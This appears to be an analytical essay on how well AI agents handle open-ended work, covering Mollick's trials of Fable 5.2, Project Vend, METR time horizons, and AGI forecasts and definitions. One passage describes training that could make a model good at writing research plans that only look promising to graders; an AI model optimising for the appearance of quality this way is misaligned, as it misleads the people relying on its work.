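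Dropping a weak hypothesis takes two judgements. Suppose an agent gives its idea a 40% chance of being right, and plans an experiment that would succeed 80% of the time if the idea is right and 20% if it is wrong. After two failed experiments, the chance that the idea is right falls to 4%:

(0.4 × 0.2²) / (0.4 × 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.8²) = 0.04

A new idea with only a 20% chance of success would now be five times as promising. But the calculation assumes that the experiment worked properly. If the agent had set a token budget too low, it could learn nothing about the idea from the failures, and it should fix the experiment and try again. So the agent has to work out whether the idea or the test was at fault. The agents in the six-day runs seem to have held on to bad ideas, while Astra at Epoch AI trusted the results of a faulty test. Either system could easily do the arithmetic, so the difficulty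 must lie in judging how much weight to give the evidence.

Very few trials let an AI run a real business. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. It tracked down unusual products that staff asked for, but it sold goods below cost, gave away discounts and lost money. A second phase later that year went better, although staff could still talk the agents into bad deals. In the AI Village, another 2025 experiment, four agents had to choose a charity and raise money for it. They collected about $2,000, with some help from viewers. All these agents used models several generations behind Fable 5.2, so their mistakes are poor evidence about current systems.

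Freelance work has changed more visibly. The Remote Labor Index has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as design and architecture. In early results reported in a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent completed six projects (2.5%) and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% fell below a professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. A missing file is a failure to carry out the job and has little to do with judging what the client wants.

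Those results are out of date. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) singles out the index as a "large and important gain" for Fable 5.2 over Opus 5.5, and concludes that the new model can handle previously impossible tasks. But Opus 5.5, the cheaper model, stayed ahead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two tests in which a judge assesses finished work, and Mowshowitz still prefers it for editing. A model that is better at hard technical problems is evidently not always better at producing work that a judge or user prefers.

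### What Fable 5.2 chose to do

Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, gave Fable 5.2 some very open-ended requests before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he considers the model "almost" AGI, defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. This definition leaves out most whole jobs, because they also involve dealing with people and the physical world.

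In one trial, Mollick asked for games on a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys. Fable had no public instructions, so it read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and worked out how to set the lights and read the knob. On the first try, it then wrote six playable games that suited the device. To do this, it had to make a good guess at what Mollick would enjoy and work through a long chain of sub-goals.

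The business trial is closer to the paper-supply request. Mollick told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues, and also produced a marketing plan and prices. Mollick would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. Fable put the chance of success at 20% to 40%, a fairly cautious estimate given how overconfident the models in Barkan and colleagues' study were.

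Here the model did decide what was worth doing, within a goal Mollick had set. But Mollick stopped it before launch because he worried that it would charge customers for something poor. Nobody found out whether it could win customers, or change course if none came. Mollick thought a few hours of human work a week might make the business viable. If that meant three hours a week, it would come to 13 hours a month, about 40 times the allowance in the original request.

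The third trial showed a clearer weakness. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a notoriously hard literature course with 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked Fable to recreate it as something fun that taught people about poetry without punishing them. Fable researched all 35 major works on the list and had other agents criticise the writing and check the facts. Mollick found no major errors and thought the project would have taken people months. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but neither Fable nor the agents checking its work had noticed it.

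Mollick ran these trials himself, choosing the requests and judging the results, so they can't show how often Fable succeeds. They do show that a language model can do more than follow detailed instructions. Mollick asked Fable to find its own unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship research, which would have been hard for an agent that always reused old ideas. Mowshowitz described the resulting study as "actually interesting and useful".

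### What the mathematical discoveries add

By November 2026, AI had settled hundreds of open mathematical questions, and Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. These results far exceed anything in the tests of office work. In most cases, though, people had chosen the problem, often decades earlier, because they thought an answer would be important, so the AI didn't have to decide whether it was worth the effort.

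The discoveries are stronger evidence on the fourth ability. Finding a hard proof involves many failed approaches, so a system that stuck with its first idea would be very unlikely to settle a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Models can therefore abandon a failing approach, at least in mathematics, where a failing argument usually has a contradiction or a gap that can be found. Failure can be harder to spot in business, where a weak plan can look reasonable for months.

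The trials cover the four abilities very unevenly.

| Trial | Inferring the goal | Choosing sub-goals | Deciding what is worth doing | Dropping a failing goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation design | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| METR's philosophical arguments | No | No | Only the judging of ideas | No |
| Epoch AI's work | Yes | Yes | In the research tasks | Partly |
| Six-day research runs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
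| Remote Labor Index | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mollick's business | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because Mollick stopped it |
| Open mathematical problems | No | Yes | Seldom | Yes, for approaches to a proof |

Outside mathematics, the evidence on dropping a failing goal comes mostly from the six-day runs, which used agents older than the best current models. None of these trials tested whether an agent would question the overall goal it had been given, as a good employee would after finding that the company had bigger problems than paper.

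### Why models do worse on open-ended work

The most common explanation is that training favours results a machine can check. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of many attempts. A proof checker can score 10,000 attempts quickly. If an expert needed half an hour to judge each research plan, 10,000 plans would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. A large laboratory could pay for that, but the expert would only be judging whether each plan looks promising. Finding out whether it is a good plan would require carrying out the research. A model trained on the expert's scores could become very good at writing plans that look promising, even if they would not work.

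Laboratories could use a model as the judge, which would be much cheaper. But a judge that rates AI output above better human work would reward the faults that Hong found. This may be one reason progress has been slower on tasks whose answers no program can mark.

The explanation fits most of the results, including the better scores for coding and data analysis at Epoch AI. It fits OpenAI's figures less well. Inference code should be fairly easy to check, because engineers can run and time it, yet agents failed three-quarters of the complex tasks. Checking a training run seems to require more judgement, yet agents succeeded at 79% of those tasks. The difficulty of a task and whether it is part of a large existing system clearly matter too.

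Lambert would first check whether the model was missing context. A model that designs an evaluation for METR may not know what METR tried last year, and an agent at OpenAI may get a request that only makes sense to people who attended a meeting. Missing context could explain many failures on short tasks, and companies could fix some of them by keeping better records.

But several of the clearest failures happened when the model already had the context. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphics, Mollick had asked for something fun, and Astra had set the faulty token budget itself. Lambert bet that a model with a well-organised archive could make good suggestions for new work. The finding that models were poor at picking up patterns from examples counts against that bet, at least for the models of October.

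Models may therefore lack an ability that neither more records nor more of the same training will supply. The best candidate is judging unfinished work. Sutton's design has a separate part for something like this, the value function. A person in Fable's place might have felt bored halfway through writing the fifteen-week course and started again. Fable wrote a better version within minutes of Mollick's complaint, so it was able to write one but hadn't recognized that the first was dull.

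That makes the gap seem narrower than a general inability to do open-ended work, but also harder to close from outside the model. Fable can often produce good work but fails to recognise it, so someone else has to judge its drafts. If the difficulty were only in producing good work, a scaffold could keep asking Fable for new drafts until one passed its own review.

Recent progress is some evidence against the view that language models permanently lack an ability needed for open-ended work. Opus 5.5 reached METR's bar for evaluation design a year after every model was clearly below it, and Fable's average on Epoch AI's tasks rose from 65% to 82%. Both are language models, and Anthropic has announced no new component for judgement. Amodei expected progress on checkable tasks to carry over to other work, and he can reasonably claim that this is what happened. However, the laboratories could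 also have trained their models directly on graded office work, and then the gains might not extend to kinds of work that nobody has graded.

Training on checkable results seems the most likely main cause of these difficulties, and missing context makes ordinary office requests even harder. The evidence doesn't yet show whether models lack an ability or have had too little practice using it. METR thinks Claude Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but is uncertain. For now, a company using such a model needs someone who can tell when a course is boring or an experiment is broken.

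## What forecasters expected, and how it has turned out

People on all sides of this debate have made forecasts with dates, but few of those dates have arrived. The forecasts about learning are also hard to score because they depend on wording like "satisfying" and "feels like".

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any office job as easily as a person does | Not due |
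| Nathan Lambert | 2025 | Something that feels like rapid adaptation by 2027 | Not due, with some early signs |
| Sholto Douglas | By January 2026 | Continual learning solved in 2026 | Very unlikely to come true |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | A good chance of solving continual learning within one or two years | Not due |
| François Chollet | March 2026 | A leading model nearly maxes out ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | Happened in about six months |
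| Oak Lab | July 2026 | An agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, in five to ten years | Not due |

### The forecasts about learning

Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest of these forecasts. Transformer quotes him predicting that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". With less than four weeks of the year left, laboratories still seem to sell models with fixed weights, though one may have gone further in private. His forecast looks more accurate if learning through notes counts. By October, leading models had begun to improve with practice at Epoch AI's board game, though only at replaying one opening.

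Others were more cautious than Douglas at the time, and their views have held up better than his. Ali Behrouz told an investor that his multi-speed design, Nested Learning, might be enough for continual learning, "but I doubt that". Bing Liu thought it was not a breakthrough and probably made models forget only "a little bit less". Karpathy thought a solution was "three or four or five" big papers away.

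Lambert's forecast is easier to meet, because a system only has to feel as if it adapts quickly, however it does so. A model that searches its old messages and keeps good notes may already feel that way to a programmer. It probably wouldn't feel that way to Epoch AI's designer, who gave Fable 5.1 many examples but couldn't teach it to make a simple chart. Lambert's forecast could therefore be right for only some jobs in 2027.

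Patel set a much higher bar, since his AI video editor would have to learn as much in six months as a human editor does. In 2025 he also gave 2028 as the date for an AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can fill out a draft tax return from a W-2, the form on which an American employer reports wages. This is the easy part of the job, because the employer has already collected the numbers. Patel does not have his AI editor yet, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030, so his 2032 date for the editor looks late.

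People who think language models are the wrong foundation have made fewer predictions with dates. Oak Lab's target falls between 2031 and 2036, so it is too early to know whether the lab will meet it. Missing it would not show that Sutton is wrong about language models.

### Chollet before and after Astra

Chollet's forecast about ARC-AGI-3 has a clearer result. When the benchmark came out, he predicted that a leading model would take about a year to score close to the maximum, depending on how much developers targeted it. In remarks that a reader posted in a Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, he said progress had been about twice as fast as he expected.

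However, the six-month figure depends on the setup, because in September Astra came close to the maximum only with the Provider Adapter. It is also debatable whether Chollet's condition about targeting was met, since the laboratories may have trained their models on similar games.

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which draws on The Decoder, reports that Chollet also brought forward his forecast for AGI, but gives no year. A six-month error on one benchmark doesn't translate into a particular number of years for general intelligence. ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to Latent Space's roundup of the OpenAI launch, so Chollet evidently expects there to be something left to measure. ARC Prize is also looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and whether an AI can improve itself.

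Chollet had long doubted that language models would reach general intelligence by growing larger. He favoured combining them with program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that explains what it has seen. Astra's shorthand notes and game-solving programs look a lot like that combination, except that the language model produced them itself. Gary Marcus had argued for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds them. Both men were right that symbols and programs would help, though for these games developers did not have to build that part separately.

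### From a time horizon to a date

Other forecasters start from METR's 50% time horizons. If the horizon is now h, the target is H and the horizon doubles every d months, the wait is:

months to wait = d × log₂(H / h)

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. If the target is six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, the horizon would have to grow about 188-fold, which takes 7.6 doublings.

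| Doubling time | Wait from November 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months (the pace since 2024) | 26 months | Early 2028 |
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 53 months | Spring 2030 |

One forecast from early 2026, based on this reasoning, gave a median of three years until AGI. It projected that models would reach a six-month horizon in early 2028 if the faster pace continued. Such models would probably let companies do AI research about twice as fast, which would speed up progress further and bring broadly human-level AI in 2028 or 2029.

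The forecaster expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had started with small amounts of reinforcement learning, so they could multiply it with little extra computing power. Once it took up a large share of their computing power, it could grow only as fast as their total computing power, which had been rising three- to fourfold a year.

METR's figures don't show that slowdown so far. If horizons had doubled every seven months, Astra's would have been about 13 hours in September 2026. If they had doubled every 3.5 months, it would have been about 34 hours. The reported figure is about 40 hours, which favours the faster pace, but this is only a rough check because METR changed its tasks in between and the estimate for Opus 4.5 could have been off by a factor of two. Extrapolating from 40 hours with the latest doubling time of 3.6 months gives January 2028, almost the same date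 as before.

Raising the target from six months of work to a full year requires one more doubling of the time horizon, which adds only a little under four months to the forecast. The forecast depends more on the assumption that long horizons on METR's tasks lead to general intelligence by speeding up the research that supplies whatever is still missing. Part of this assumption already has some support, since METR found that well-scoped work at Anthropic was speeding up while models were still far short of a six-month horizon.

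Progress is more doubtful on work that isn't well scoped. Naam estimated that horizons on companies' own work are 33 to 41 times shorter, a gap of about five doublings. If he is right and these horizons also double every 3.6 months, ordinary work would follow roughly a year and a half later. If judgement improves more slowly than programming, the delay could be many years, and METR's curve doesn't show how many.

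### What two surveys asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 AI experts for a report in March 2025. Of those who responded, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Herd could have given the same answer, because someone who thinks a model needs episodic memory and executive function doesn't expect scaling alone to work. Yet the answer is often taken as a rejection of language models. The question also specified no date, and the respondents had not yet seen AI settle hundreds of open mathematical problems. The survey is good evidence that most experts in early 2025 thought something was missing, but it doesn't show whether they thought a scaffold could supply it.

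*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 by AI experts and by superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests. They estimated when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile, meaning those better than nine in ten of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

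That condition makes the dates earlier than they would otherwise be. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the milestone won't arrive by 2100, and gives 2050 as the median date if it does. The forecaster's overall probability that it arrives by 2050 is then only 40% (half of 80%), so the date by which they would give it even odds of arriving is later than 2050.

The word "every", by contrast, makes the expected date later, because a single occupation where AI lags can delay the whole milestone. If there were 100 occupations and AI overtook the best professionals in ten more each year from 2027, it would lead in most of them during 2032 but in all of them only in 2036. Two people who agreed about the pace would therefore give dates four years apart if one was asked about most occupations and the other about every occupation. The gap would probably be wider, because the last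 ten occupations are likely to be the hardest.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Some people think AGI has already arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to Fortune (2026), he thought the era might begin with an AI that operates a computer as a person does. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman as conceding that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing".

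A reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that he said AGI no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept. The agreement used to contain terms triggered by AGI, but a fixed period has replaced them, so this declaration had no contractual consequences. It came on the day OpenAI launched a product. Information Age reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here, or close.

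Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compares the statement with the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which Astra doesn't appear to meet. Working without help, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the company's own research tasks lasting two to four hours. Astra also scored about 80 points lower than its predecessor on GDPval-AA. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means the judge would prefer the older model's work about 61% of the time.

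A Huxiu article describes a small shop in San Francisco whose AI manager fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without thinking, and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop is weak evidence, especially without a human manager's results for comparison. The same article cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected, a large effect on one group. Neither finding is evidence that AI already does most paid work better than people.

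ARC Prize, which judges a system by how efficiently it learns, did not accept the claim either. The Next Web quotes the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Marcus predicted on launch day that Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and do best where answers can be verified. Epoch AI's results over the next two months matched his prediction for Astra, though Fable 5.2 soon did considerably better on the same kind of work.

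### Different definitions or different expectations

Brockman and Knoop judged the same model from the same test scores, so they must have differed over what "AGI" means and how much proof it requires, rather than how fast AI would improve. The same goes for Lambert, who thought the models of 2025 were already a form of AGI, and Mollick, who thought in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 was almost there. Huxiu argues that the continuing dispute shows AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would end it. But a real arrival might not end it. A system that did most paid work well but learned new skills slowly could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter and fail Chollet's, and people would still disagree about whether it was AGI.

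Definitions explain much less of the gap between forecasts for the future. In October 2026, Hassabis expected a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind within two to three years, so by 2029 at the latest. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 for a milestone that is about as demanding. It is less demanding in one way, because an AI could excel at every office job without having every human ability. Wording like "every" and the condition about this century might account for several years of the difference, but most of the two-decade gap must come from different expectations about progress.

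Forecasters can also change their expectations quickly without changing their definition, as Patel did in 2026. The institute's panel answered before Astra and before most of the mathematical results that changed his mind, so part of the difference between its forecast and Hassabis's may be due to the poll's date. Asking the same people the same question again would show how much.
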